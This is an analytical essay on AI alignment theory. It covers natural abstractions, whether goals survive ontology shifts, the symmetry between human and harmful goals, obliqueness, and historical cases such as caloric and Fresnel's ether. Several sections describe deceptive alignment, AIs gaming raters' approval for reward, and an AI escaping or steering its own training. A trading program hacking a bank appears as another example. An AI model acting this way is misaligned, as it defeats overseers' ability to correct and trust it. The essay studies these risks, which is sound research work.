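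Much of what remains of the dispute seems to concern new cases. A machine can learn how people classify things they have already judged, but if nobody has considered a case, the data contain no verdict on it. Yudkowsky's example is a trainer who wants paperclips for their own sake and teaches an AI the concept from examples, with staples as near misses. Later the AI thinks of paperclips the size of molecules. The trainer never thought of these and might have rejected them after some agonising. Testing whether they hold paper together wouldn't help, because this trainer doesn't want paperclips for holding paper. The AI could ask the trainer, but "ask" and "the trainer" are concepts with boundaries too. (A drugged trainer can also say yes.)

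### A tree, a life and a good life

The world contains a lot of redundant information about trees. A leaf, a root or a piece of bark is enough to identify an oak, and one oak gives information about the others. This redundancy depends partly on how many trees there are. If all but one died, most of the last tree's DNA sequence would no longer predict anything far away.

The boundary of "tree" is vague, since some plants could pass for either trees or shrubs, but this hardly matters for prediction. A commenter on *Unnatural Categories* explained that people choose their everyday categories so that few real things fall near the edge, whereas someone who communicates a goal has to get the grey areas right too. An agent can also create things at the edge. A reader of *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* imagined people introducing new tree species to one side of the existing range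 and then having to debate whether they count. An agent that wanted as many trees as possible might breed the smallest plant that qualifies and fill warehouses with it. Someone who loves forests would object because of what they love about forests, not because of botany.

Being alive also leaves plenty of evidence. A pulse, breathing, warm skin and speech normally go together, so for most of history any one of them was usually enough to tell that someone was alive. In the terms of the theorems, being alive was very nearly redundant, and on average it still is. If one in 100,000 people with a heartbeat has lost nearly all brain function, someone who feels a pulse has only about 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about whether the brain is working, far less than the 0.058 bits for the median of Carol's coin. But the rare exceptions behind that uncertainty are the people whose status is in dispute.

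Terri Schiavo was an American woman who continued to breathe for years after severe brain damage, while her relatives fought in court over whether to end her life support. A scan can show how much of a brain remains, but people still have to decide how much must remain for switching off life support to count as killing a person. Yudkowsky argues that no experiment could settle this until people agree on which facts are morally relevant.

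Arbital's entry describes a similar case with a trained AI. Programmers teach it that Alice and Bob are people and that rocks, shoes and cats are not. It then encounters a brain frozen in the hope of later revival. By many physical measures this brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the simplest category of "person" that fits the training examples would probably exclude it. Someone who wanted to avoid killing people would be careful with the brain because the person might be recoverable, but none of the examples involved that consideration.

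Flourishing is a harder case still. The evidence for it includes people's health, their friendships and what they say about their lives, but these are only loosely related and each can mislead. As Wentworth notes, a smiling face may be a rictus grin. These signs may also not measure any single quantity in the way that thermometers measure temperature.

Even complete information might not settle whether someone is happy or flourishing. Yudkowsky asks whether someone has "true happiness" if electrodes permanently stimulate their brain's pleasure centre. Observers could agree about every fact of this person's brain and experience and still disagree about the answer, because by "true happiness" people largely mean happiness that is worth having. Value judgements mostly affect unusual cases of trees and lives, but they affect ordinary cases of flourishing too, such as whether a rich and lonely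 person is doing better than a poor and sociable one.

This makes the distinction between inputs and values harder to draw. People want their children to flourish, so flourishing looks like an input. But judging whether a child is flourishing means weighing health against freedom and pleasure against achievement, which $u$ was supposed to do. Wentworth could reply that the real inputs are things like health and pleasure, and that "flourishing" is a name for part of $u$. The reply is reasonable, but it moves much of what people care about from the claim Wentworth is confident in to the one Wentworth is agnostic about.

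### Too many natural concepts

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner raised a different worry in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022). People talk about one another in many ways, suited to different contexts, and more than one of these includes something called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then rule out most concepts, but designers would still need very careful examples to pick out the right one from many similar ones.

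*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, connects Steiner's worry with the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. It illustrates the claim with a gear that has rotational velocity $\omega$ and temperature $T$. A mind could in principle track only the mixture $a\omega + bT$, and varying $a$ and $b$ smoothly would give a continuous family of concepts. Such mixtures are mostly useless for gears, because speed and temperature affect different things. Ideas of a good life look much more like mixtures. People weigh comfort against freedom, and the weights seem to vary gradually from person to person, so the worry is more serious for values than for their inputs.

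*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly, and the most natural concept here may be a minimal model of what the various conceptions of human values have in common. A commenter objected that this concedes the main point, since machines would then learn a concept that differs from the values people want them to pursue. The author thought that pursuing the common core would still avoid an existential catastrophe, but gave no argument for this. The core could leave out much of what people value. If all conceptions of a good life include freedom from pain but disagree about adventure, an agent that optimises the core has no reason to preserve any adventure.

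A commenter on Steiner's post suggested that the AI would only need to solve one technical problem, understand what it means to leave no weird side effects, and then shut down. This resembles Wentworth's preference for starting with science and engineering. Such an AI would need to know less about human values, but judging which side effects are "weird" still depends on values, unless the designers settle for counting every side effect.

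### Knowing a value and holding it

Even an AI with a perfect concept of human values might not pursue them. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that research on natural abstractions doesn't address the most important bottlenecks in alignment. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said the main need is "motivation control", or shaping an AI's motives so that it isn't indifferent to human welfare, as a sociopath is.

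Byrnes's picture of the brain helps explain why he separates motives from concepts. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which picks up knowledge over a lifetime, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and rewards. The learning subsystem can learn almost anything, including what other people want, without that becoming a goal. For example, a good con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, without wanting to fulfill them.

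In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth still argues for working on concepts, because understanding them is a "robust bottleneck", an obstacle on many different routes to alignment. The two positions are compatible, since steering an AI towards human welfare requires both something inside it that represents human welfare and a way to connect its decisions to that representation.

*Alignment By Default* describes how training might make the connection, and how it might fail to. Suppose an AI has learned to predict people and has a variable $V$ for what they value. It can also predict $A$, the approval that human raters will give. In a second stage of training, the raters reward it for actions they approve of. Wentworth hopes that the AI will base its decisions on $V$, because $V$ is simple and already available, and that the ratings will be too noisy for it to discover that using $A$ would bring more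 reward.

If the only noise in the ratings comes from random slips, no other concept can predict them better than $V$. But suppose that a confident tone consistently fools the raters in one case out of a hundred. A hundred ratings will contain about one such case, which could be mistaken for a random slip. A million ratings will contain about 10,000, and in all of them an AI that bases its decisions on $A$ will earn more reward than one that uses $V$. Better data therefore doesn't necessarily help. Wentworth acknowledged that the data would have to be good enough to pick out human values but not good enough to reveal how people collected it, and that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. Given a simple embedding of values, Wentworth put the chance of success at 10–20%. Combined with the 70%, this gives the overall figure of about 10%.

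Developers could try many training objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do what people want. But this also selects for AIs that merely look aligned, and Wentworth considered such deception the most likely way for the plan to fail. Nobody would have a reliable way to tell whether the plan had worked.

Some researchers hope to make the connection by hand. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes a plan to find the part of an AI that works like a utility function and replace it with the AI's own representation of what its users value. Researchers would have to recognise that representation, and Wentworth thought in 2020 that they didn't yet know what type of mathematical object to look for. They would also have to find the AI's current goal, and a commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay pointed out that it might not exist as a separate object in the network.

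Wentworth and Yudkowsky largely agree on this part of the problem. Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in a direction its builders choose, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doesn't expect machine learning to do this either, and hopes for a different way of setting an AI's goals.

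## Whether stable concepts protect harmful goals as well as human ones

A kind person and a sadist need the same concept of suffering, because both have to recognise it, predict what will cause it and tell real pain from faked pain. They differ only in whether they want less suffering or more. If learning neuroscience leaves the concept intact, it does so for both of them.

In a new world model, an agent with utility $U(G)$ scores the latents $\Lambda$ by $U(g(\Lambda))$, where $g$ is the function that recovers $G$ from them. An agent with a different utility $V(G)$ scores them by $V(g(\Lambda))$. Both use the same $g$, so its errors affect both. If $g$ gives the wrong value of $G$ with probability $\delta$, and scores lie between 0 and 1, the error in each agent's average score is at most $\delta$. A goal is *misaligned* if a capable agent pursuing it would act against what people want.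 If goals are stable because their concepts are natural, a misaligned goal is as stable as a good one whose concept is equally natural.

This *symmetry argument* makes the natural abstraction hypothesis less reassuring. Taylor's objection to orthogonality gave some reason to expect an arbitrary goal, like making paperclips, to break down or change as an agent learned deeper physics. If "paperclip" is a natural abstraction, the agent will still have the concept afterwards, and that reason largely disappears. Conversely, anyone who expects ontology shifts to damage a goal that people have carefully given to an AI should expect similar damage to misaligned goals.

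However, people may lose what they wanted from an agent if its concern for them drifts, while a harmful goal can drift and remain just as harmful. For example, an agent with the goal of making paperclips may end up making staples. Most possible goals leave out most of what people care about, so drift in a harmful goal helps people only if the agent stops acting or happens to arrive at a much better goal.

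### Five goals compared

A concept is easier to carry into a new model if it meets the redundancy condition, meaning that it can be inferred from each of several separate parts of the world. The table applies this condition to five goals. The ratings are rough judgements because nobody has measured these concepts.

| Goal | What reveals it | How well the world records it | What could split the concept |
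|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Hardness, density and crystal structure, in any piece of the stone | Very well | Diamond made of carbon-14 |
| Paperclips | The shape and springiness of each clip, and the offices that use them | Well, for ordinary clips | Clips the size of molecules |
| A high reward counter | The counter, and perhaps a few logs | Poorly | Copying or replacing the counter |
| Human approval | Ratings, words, faces and later behavior | Fairly well, if nobody manipulates people | Flattery, deception or drugs |
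| Human flourishing | Health, friendships and what people say about their lives | Weakly | Conflicts between health, pleasure and freedom |

The ratings are for recognising a single case. Examining one crystal doesn't show how much diamond there is in the world, so an agent that wants as much diamond as possible has to find the crystals separately and add them up.

Crude goals are not always better protected than human ones, although comparing the first row with the last suggests they are. The goal "Keep this particular molecule in the left half of the room" is very simple but badly recorded, because almost nothing else in the room reveals where the molecule is. Some human goals, such as keeping people alive, fed and warm, are well recorded because they depend on facts that leave plenty of evidence, even if some borderline cases are disputed.

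A goal can be stable without being well recorded, as the reward counter shows. De Blanc noted of AIXI that a goal about the numbers arriving on a reward channel needs no translation. A goal that refers to a physical counter in a particular computer is less secure. If engineers replace that computer, or the agent copies it a thousand times, the agent has to decide which counter matters.

Crude goals may also have the advantage of leaving less to interpret. An agent that fully endorses one explicit quantity has little reason to ask what it really wants, whereas an agent with many vague and conflicting wishes has to interpret them repeatedly, and each step could go wrong. But many wishes can help when a concept splits, as "diamond" does over whether carbon-14 counts, because the other wishes can decide the new case.

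A machine's knowledge of human concepts doesn't make it more likely to have good goals than bad ones. One argument for the opposite claim, that human goals are favoured, is that billions of human brains and a vast amount of writing record what people care about, so a machine that learns from this writing will acquire human concepts in great detail. But the same writing describes cruelty, greed and revenge, and a machine could learn all of these concepts equally well.

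A more ambitious version of the claim is that very different agents would want similar things after enough reflection. A commenter on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay by the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2022), calls this the *generic value hypothesis*. If reflection shapes the result more than the starting point does, even a loosely aligned AI might end up close to what humanity would want. The commenter thinks this is more likely for AIs that have not committed to an explicit proxy, but doubts that such AIs would use the universe in ways people would highly value. The commenter considers it only somewhat likely that they would spend a little of their computing power on human welfare.

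### An agent that defends its goal

Ruthenis's essay describes a different source of stability, in which agents protect their goals on purpose. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point in training after which an AI's capabilities rise very fast, as human capabilities did once civilisation developed. Ruthenis imagines an AI that works out how its training operates and then steers or escapes it. Safety methods that rely on human feedback, or on people being a threat to the AI, would stop working. But Ruthenis argues that if people had given the AI a safe goal before this point, it would keep that goal.

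When this AI encountered a new ontology, it would rebind its goal. Ruthenis calls this *goal translation* and lists it as one of three unsolved problems, along with specifying a safe goal and getting that goal into the AI.

The argument applies equally to harmful goals. Ruthenis's main example of an AI that protects its goal is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI whose goal differs from its trainers' behaves well so that training won't change that goal.

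Ruthenis even thinks the sharp left turn is good news, because designers would only have to align a system of roughly human ability, which would then protect its own goal. Without the turn, they would have to keep the AI's goal aligned until the AI was vastly more intelligent than they were and used concepts they couldn't follow. But people are not very good at protecting their values, and a system of similar ability might not be either. It could let training alter its goal slightly, or misunderstand what it wants and make the mistake permanent.

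Ruthenis had argued that human values survived the rise of civilisation, but several commenters disputed the analogy between people and AIs. One replied that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment, and would have run a galaxy very badly by today's standards. The commenter suspected that those who see continuity choose examples such as love, jokes and healthy trees because these have lasted. Another pointed out that people stay roughly the same partly because they can't edit their own source code, whereas an AI could edit its own.

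A further objection is that keeping a goal is easier than making inconsistent preferences coherent. An AI might be reasonably well aligned at human level and still have inconsistent preferences. As it becomes more capable, it has to make them more coherent, which may scramble them. This objection applies more to human goals than to a goal like making paperclips, because an AI that starts with a single simple goal has less to make coherent.

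Ruthenis later became less confident in the claim about people because of shard theory, an account in which values consist of many context-dependent influences. Ruthenis came to think even two modern people's values would probably turn into different utility functions. Stone Age and modern people might still agree after thousands of years of thought, but perhaps only on something as general as satisfying the preferences of all sapient beings. A commenter doubted that Stone Age people would ever arrive at the concept of "sapient" unless other parts of their environment changed first.

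Ruthenis defended a stronger view in the discussion of alignment researcher Richard Ngo's *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* (2022). Ngo had suggested that some values are hard to keep once one understands them deeply. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may realise that every decision is a kind of bet. Ruthenis replied that real values survive and only beliefs and plans change. A child who expects a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it still values cake, and a believer who loses their faith would still value God if God existed.

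Other commenters thought the two cases differ, because for some believers God is what makes everything else good. One described a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then learns that nothing in its universe can have any. Ruthenis agreed that the universe would be worthless to this robot, but thought its values would stay the same.

Ruthenis also suggested that values might be defined as whatever survives an ontology shift. This would make the claim true, but it would not help predict what an agent will do. If an AI learned physics and stopped making paperclips, the definition would imply that it had never valued paperclips, and nobody could have known this beforehand.

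One commenter asked about a goal that its owner would hate. Suppose someone discovers that their hidden final goal has always been to end the world, and that they can prevent this only by sacrificing themselves. Ruthenis thought that a person might make the sacrifice, but that by their own true values it would be a mistake, caused by habits of thought they picked up while hiding the goal from themselves. Most people would probably hope that the person makes this mistake. For a harmful AI to reject its own goal in the same way, it would need some other motive strong enough to override that goal.

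### The same goal in new circumstances

A goal can become dangerous without changing. Suppose a company builds a trading program whose goal is to have as much money in its account as possible. At first, the best way to get money is to buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where people need them. Later, the program learns that it can break into the bank's computers and change the balance. Its goal is the same as before, and its concept of money is accurate. It served customers only because that was the best way it had to get money.

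This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on an AI to preserve its own goal. People may choose the goal because it leads to good behavior in the situations they have seen, but the AI may later gain options that nobody considered. If the goal leads to bad behavior once the AI has those options, preserving it perfectly would also preserve that flaw.

The program would be safer if it noticed that money had been a stand-in for people getting what they want, and pursued that goal instead. Armstrong's concept extrapolation is meant to produce this kind of insight. But the program would then have two possible goals, and it would still need a reason to choose the one its owners prefer.

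### The obliqueness thesis

The symmetry argument assumes that an agent's goal is a separate part of it, so that $U$ can stay the same while the agent's beliefs improve. Taylor doubts this. *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and *diagonality*, a view Taylor connects with the philosopher Nick Land, which holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks that greater intelligence changes values without making them all the same.

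Taylor very roughly guesses that the relationship is "3 degrees off" from diagonal, but admits it is unclear what question this answers. One commenter guessed 60 degrees, which is much closer to orthogonal, and thought an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal whose ontology closely matches reality. This would leave room for many harmful goals.

Besides the argument about ontology, Taylor gives one based on a duality between beliefs and values. Let $P(w)$ be the probability an agent assigns to a world $w$, and let $U(a,w)$ be its utility if it takes action $a$ in that world. Choose any feature of worlds, such as rain, and let $e(w)$ be 1 if it rains in $w$ and 0 otherwise. Now define a second agent with

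$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\,(1+e(w)), \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{1+e(w)}$$

The factors cancel when probability and utility are multiplied, so the two agents always make the same choice. For example, one agent thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, while the other thinks it is 1/2 but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. Both will take an umbrella on the same days.

Behavior therefore doesn't determine which part of an agent is belief and which is value. Taylor argues that since more intelligent agents have different beliefs, it would be odd if their values were unaffected. Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments, and it has a gap. A programmer who has stored an agent's utility function in a particular file knows which part is the goal, even if an observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell.

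Another of Taylor's arguments uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability can settle at any value, so reasoning doesn't force all such systems to agree. But the probability changes before settling, as the algorithm makes it consistent with other probabilities. If an agent represented its utilities this way, its view of what is valuable would shift as it reasoned, even without new evidence.

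Taylor also points out that simple minds cannot maximise expected utility in a complex world, because the calculations are too hard. Agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive, so more intelligent agents should tend towards consistency. This is a good reason to expect the form of an agent's preferences to change with intelligence. It is a weaker reason to expect their content to change, since an agent could become more consistent about wanting paperclips.

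In the discussion of the essay, Taylor explained why translating a goal is hard. Ideally, a new ontology would agree with the old one and add detail. In practice, the move from Newton's physics to relativity was more like discovering that a house has extra rooms and that its doors lead to different places. One could measure and minimise the distortion between the two ontologies, roughly as de Blanc's procedure does. But Taylor sees no reason why a rational agent must accept one measure of distortion over another, and thinks the choice looks more like a preference.

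The translation theorems address this for a redundant variable in a pure refinement, because the new latents determine the variable and no measure of distortion is needed. They address it less well when the change also corrects old predictions, as the change to relativity did.

If Taylor is right, human goals are no safer than harmful ones. Taylor thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with people's current values, and recommends paying more attention to how modest increases in intelligence affect people. A commenter replied that alignment is as important as ever unless all superintelligences end up with the same values. Taylor disagreed, arguing that people would have less influence, and that it would have to pass through a translation that changes what they value.

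### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor and predicts where values will drift. It argues that when agents improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will do better than those that value paperclips. The dispute is about which agents will last. Neither this essay nor another critique, *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), denies that the space of possible minds is very large.

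The essay offers human history as weak evidence. An urge to explore the next valley developed into a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a desire for status somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics. In the essay's view, intelligence made these simple drives more general, so it is strange to expect a far more intelligent machine to keep a rigid and petty goal.

This would not save people. The essay predicts that the winners will care about increasing intelligence, and they may be indifferent to whether humans survive. A goal of protecting human flourishing would also take effort to translate as the world model deepens, probably more than a goal of making paperclips.

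One reply is that this doesn't address the orthogonality thesis, which concerns the minds that someone could build. An engineer who understood intelligence deeply might build a paperclip maximiser without special difficulty, even if such machines would seldom win a contest. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but people who worry about misaligned AI usually want to know which agents will arise.

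Competition also doesn't always favour intelligence. A commenter pointed out that ants are very successful because they suit their environments. Small, simple programs that copied themselves quickly and stole useful mechanisms from one another might also outcompete very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

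The objection about competition that the essay takes most seriously is that an agent with a crude goal may only have to win once. If it gains a decisive lead early, it could shut out all its rivals. The essay replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully foresee, all of which require more intelligence. But this shows only that the agent would need intelligence as a means. With no rivals left, it could spend some of its resources on paperclips without being outcompeted.

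The essay also argues that it is contradictory for an agent to be reflective enough to defeat everyone yet never notice that its goal is an accident of training. But the agent could notice and not mind, just as many people know that evolution gave them their love for their children and still love them.

### Keeping the old concept

An agent that no longer finds the concept of a paperclip useful for prediction could still keep the part of its old mind that recognised paperclips. It could run this classifier only when it needs to judge a result, and use better concepts for everything else. Natural concepts would make its goal easier to keep, but they would not be necessary.

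As a rough estimate, suppose the agent uses $10^{15}$ operations to work out each plan, and checks a thousand imagined scenes per plan with a classifier that takes $10^9$ operations per scene. The classifier then uses $10^{12}$ operations, a thousandth of what the agent uses for planning.

Competition could magnify even a small cost. Suppose a translation cost slows an agent's growth by a fraction $c$. In the time that a rival grows by a factor of $F$, the agent grows only by $F^{1-c}$, so the rival ends up larger by a factor of

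$$\frac{F}{F^{\,1-c}} = F^{\,c}$$

Let $F$ be $10^{50}$, roughly the growth from a tonne of matter to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. The rival then ends up about 12% larger if $c$ is 0.1%, about three times as large if $c$ is 1%, and a hundred thousand times as large if $c$ is 10%. The argument from selection is therefore strong only if translation takes at least a few percent of an agent's effort throughout its growth.

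The agent might avoid even the smaller burden by not consulting its classifier until it has finished growing. While it grows, nearly any goal calls for energy, materials and knowledge, so it can pursue those directly. The essay's answer to this kind of reply is that competition also selects for motives that hold up under reflection and surprise. This argument is separate from the one about burden, and it works only if the agent is likely to lose its goal while it waits.

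*Orthogonality is expensive* points out that an agent with a separate goal and a general planner can switch goals easily, but needs an enormous amount of computation to plan from scratch at every step. Practical systems therefore turn much of their planning into learned habits, which take less computation but may work very badly for any other goal. This supports Taylor's view that goals and intelligence are entangled in efficient agents, but it doesn't imply that the goals will dissolve. An agent whose habits all serve making paperclips might find it hard to pursue anything else, and if an ontology shift made those habits useless, it could train new ones with its old classifier.

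A stored classifier also makes mistakes, especially when a powerful agent searches for things the classifier will accept. An agent that keeps an old paperclip classifier may fill the world with objects that the classifier mislabels as paperclips. For people, this would be about as bad as a world full of real paperclips. But if an agent keeps an old classifier for human flourishing and fills the world with things mislabeled as flourishing, people lose nearly everything they hoped for. Both goals are equally stable in the sense of the symmetry argument, but the good one needs a far more accurate concept to remain good, so natural concepts may matter more for human goals than for harmful ones.

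### Preserving values on purpose

The agents discussed so far have had to keep their goals without outside help. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, examines what a powerful institution could do to preserve a set of values. It assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It concludes that such an institution could probably pursue a wide variety of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The report does not predict that any institution will do so.

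The first step is to store the values in enough detail, which is hard to do in writing. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a moral problem created by a new technology, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to work it out. With AGI, an institution could store an entire mind that had discussed the values with its founders, including how to apply them in many unusual cases. The institution could consult this mind whenever it was in doubt.

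Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly. Keeping several copies makes errors in individual bits easy to correct, because the chance that most copies are wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Storing the copies in different places keeps a local disaster from destroying them all. This part of the argument seems solid.

The report expresses less confidence that the AIs would keep acting on the stored values. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits and patterns of thought, and if AGI is similar, learning new things could change what it wants. As a safeguard, the report suggests that the institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. It could also have many AIs decide independently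 and take a majority vote.

Voting works well against random drift. If each of 11 AIs has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that a majority has drifted is only about 0.03%. But after an ontology shift, such as learning that their old concept of a person divides into two, all 11 may be confused for the same reason. To judge a case that involves the new physics, even a fresh copy of the original mind has to learn that physics, and it then faces the same rebinding problem.

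The report partly addresses this by suggesting that several fresh copies be informed in different ways and then discuss the case. If the concept is a natural abstraction, the copies should tend to agree however they learned about the new ontology. If they can't agree, the institution could keep its AIs away from the kind of information that caused the dispute and settle for a decision that is safe but not ideal. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

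These safeguards would work for democracy, for reverence towards a particular religion, or for the wishes of a dictator. The report therefore treats stable institutions as both a possible existential risk and a possible way to protect humane values. However, it allows that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually converge on similar behavior, for instance if there are moral truths they would all discover and act on. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could keep whatever values they started with.

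## Cases from science and human life

No institution is old enough to show whether values can last a million years, but people have kept their goals through large changes of world view, in science and in their own lives. These changes are the closest thing we have to case studies of rebinding.

### Temperature, caloric and species

In the eighteenth century, the temperature of a room was whatever a good thermometer showed, and good thermometers disagreed. Liquids expand unevenly as they warm, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that match at two points on the scale can differ by several degrees in between. A gardener who wanted a greenhouse at 20 degrees therefore had a slightly vague goal. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that does not depend on any particular liquid. Physicists now define the temperature $T$ of an object at constant volume by

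$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial E}$$

where $E$ is the object's energy and $S$ is its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit its large-scale description. A cold object gains more entropy from a given amount of energy than a hot one loses, so heat flows from hot to cold until the temperatures match. Over this whole history, the gardener's goal became more precise and otherwise stayed the same.

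A more extreme goal, such as making something as hot as possible, would have run into trouble with negative temperatures. In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound put atomic nuclei in a crystal into a state in which extra energy lowers their entropy, which makes their temperature negative. Such nuclei give heat to anything with a positive temperature, so in that sense they are hotter than the Sun. An agent with this goal would have to decide whether "hottest" meant the highest numerical temperature or the greatest tendency to give off heat.

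In the late eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. Scientists later abandoned this theory, though it made some good predictions. If someone mixes a litre of water at 20 °C with a litre at 80 °C, the caloric should spread evenly and leave the mixture at about 50 °C, as it does. But friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing, which Count Rumford noticed while supervising the boring of cannon in Munich. This is hard to reconcile with a fluid that cannot be created.

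Suppose an engineer in 1820 wanted to keep the amount of caloric in a gas constant. Two modern quantities could each be what the engineer cared about. Caloric behaves like energy in mixing experiments, but more like entropy in an ideal heat engine. If the gas expands into an empty tank, with no heat getting in or out, its energy stays the same while its entropy rises. The engineer would then have to decide which of the two to keep constant, while someone who only wanted a warm house would not have to make that choice.

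Chemists once thought that burning and rusting things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They later explained both processes by oxidation, so losing phlogiston became gaining oxygen. A blacksmith who wanted to keep the phlogiston in a piece of iron should now want to keep oxygen out, and a coat of grease serves either goal. A chemist who wanted a bottle of pure phlogiston has no equivalent goal in the new theory, although some chemists thought for a while that hydrogen was phlogiston.

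Biologists still use the concept of a species, but its boundaries have become less sharp. Many naturalists before Darwin took species to be fixed kinds with separate origins, whereas in evolutionary biology they are branches of a family tree that separate gradually. For most animals this hardly matters, because body shape, DNA and choice of mate sort individuals into the same groups. In the theorems' terms, the species is close to redundant over these. *Ensatina* salamanders, which live in a ring of mountains around California's Central Valley, are an exception. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but where its two ends meet in the south, they mostly don't, so there is no good place on the ring to divide one species from another.

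Conservationists try to save species, so the way animals are divided into species affects what they do. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, treated all giraffes as one species until 2025 and now recognises four. When giraffes counted as one species, protecting one large population could have been enough to save it from extinction. Although the animals are the same, saving four species takes more land and money.

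Ordinary goals survived all these changes fairly well. The goals that fared worse pushed a concept to an extreme, needed an exact count, or were about the theoretical entity itself. A goal's stability seems to depend heavily on whether people care about the entities in a theory or about effects that any later theory will also have to explain.

### What survives when scientists drop a theory

Philosophers of science have argued about cases like these for decades, although they were asking about truth, not goals. Hilary Putnam held that scientific realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. On this view, a theory that keeps predicting experiments correctly must be at least approximately true (Stemeroff, 2022). Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories whose central objects do not exist, such as phlogiston, caloric and the ether,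 a medium that supposedly carried light. The success of current theories therefore does not guarantee that their objects are real either.

Laudan's list is a reason to be wary of attaching goals to the central objects of the best current theory. People who attached goals to caloric acted reasonably, since it belonged to the best theory of heat they had.

John Worrall tried to do justice to both arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall introduced the position in 1989, and the main example came from optics. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether. Maxwell's theory explains it by an electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the ether altogether. Yet Fresnel's equations for reflection are still in the textbooks. One of them is, apart from a sign,

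$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

Here $I$ and $R$ are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected light, for one direction of polarisation. The incoming and refracted rays make angles $i$ and $r$ with a line perpendicular to the surface. If such light hits window glass at 45°, $r$ is about 28° and the ratio is about 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of the energy. Fresnel's ether theory and Maxwell's field theory give the same answer. Worrall concluded that the form or structure of Fresnel's theory had survived, which is more than its successful predictions but less than its full content.

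A shopkeeper who wants less glare from a window can keep that goal after physics abandons the ether, but a physicist who wants to know how fast the Earth moves through the ether can't, because the new theory has no ether.

But structure alone may not be enough to keep a goal stable. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to an earlier structural view. He argued that if a theory claims only that *some* relations with a certain pattern exist, the claim is true of almost any collection with enough members. A goal stated as pure structure would have a similar fault, because an agent could find the pattern nearly anywhere. Saatsi (2005), who thinks philosophers have largely misunderstood Newman's problem, defends a different account of the step from Fresnel to Maxwell. In this account, the properties responsible for a theory's success survive, and quite different kinds of stuff can have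 those properties. This seems closer to what a goal needs. Temperature is such a property, since both a gas and the radiation in a furnace can have a temperature.

The equations may have survived for practical reasons. Stemeroff cites a worry from the philosopher Stathis Psillos that keeping structure might be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists who had working equations for reflection had good reason to keep them, whatever they thought about the ether. A mind that had never learned those equations would lack this reason, so the history is weaker evidence about minds in general than about physicists. But any mind that wanted to predict reflections would need a method that gives the same 9%.

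### Choices that physics does not make

Thermodynamics is the favourite example of an old theory that a deeper one absorbed. A critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis argued in 2026 that observers make substantial choices even in thermodynamics. The critic compares natural latents to the philosopher Ernest Nagel's "bridge laws", which connect the terms of an old theory to those of a new one so that the old laws follow from the new. Strictly speaking, the old laws often don't follow. Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, whereas in Newton's theory gravity weakens with height. The difference between the bottom and the top of the Leaning Tower of Pisa is only about 0.002%, but because of it Newton's theory implies only an approximation to Galileo's law.

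The critic's main argument about heat is that the large-scale description depends on a choice that the microscopic physics does not determine. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so even a small box of gas has infinitely many possible arrangements. To calculate a finite entropy, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells. Classical theory does not determine the size of the cells, and a different size gives a different entropy.

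This is right about entropy but has less force against temperature. Let $\Omega(E)$ be the total volume of possibilities for $N$ molecules with energy $E$, and let $h$ be the size of a cell for each of the three directions in which a molecule can move. Then

$$S = k \ln \frac{\Omega(E)}{h^{3N}} = k \ln \Omega(E) - 3Nk \ln h$$

where $k$ is a constant. The last term does not depend on the energy, so it vanishes from $\partial S/\partial E$. Two physicists who choose different cell sizes will disagree about the entropy of the gas and agree about its temperature.

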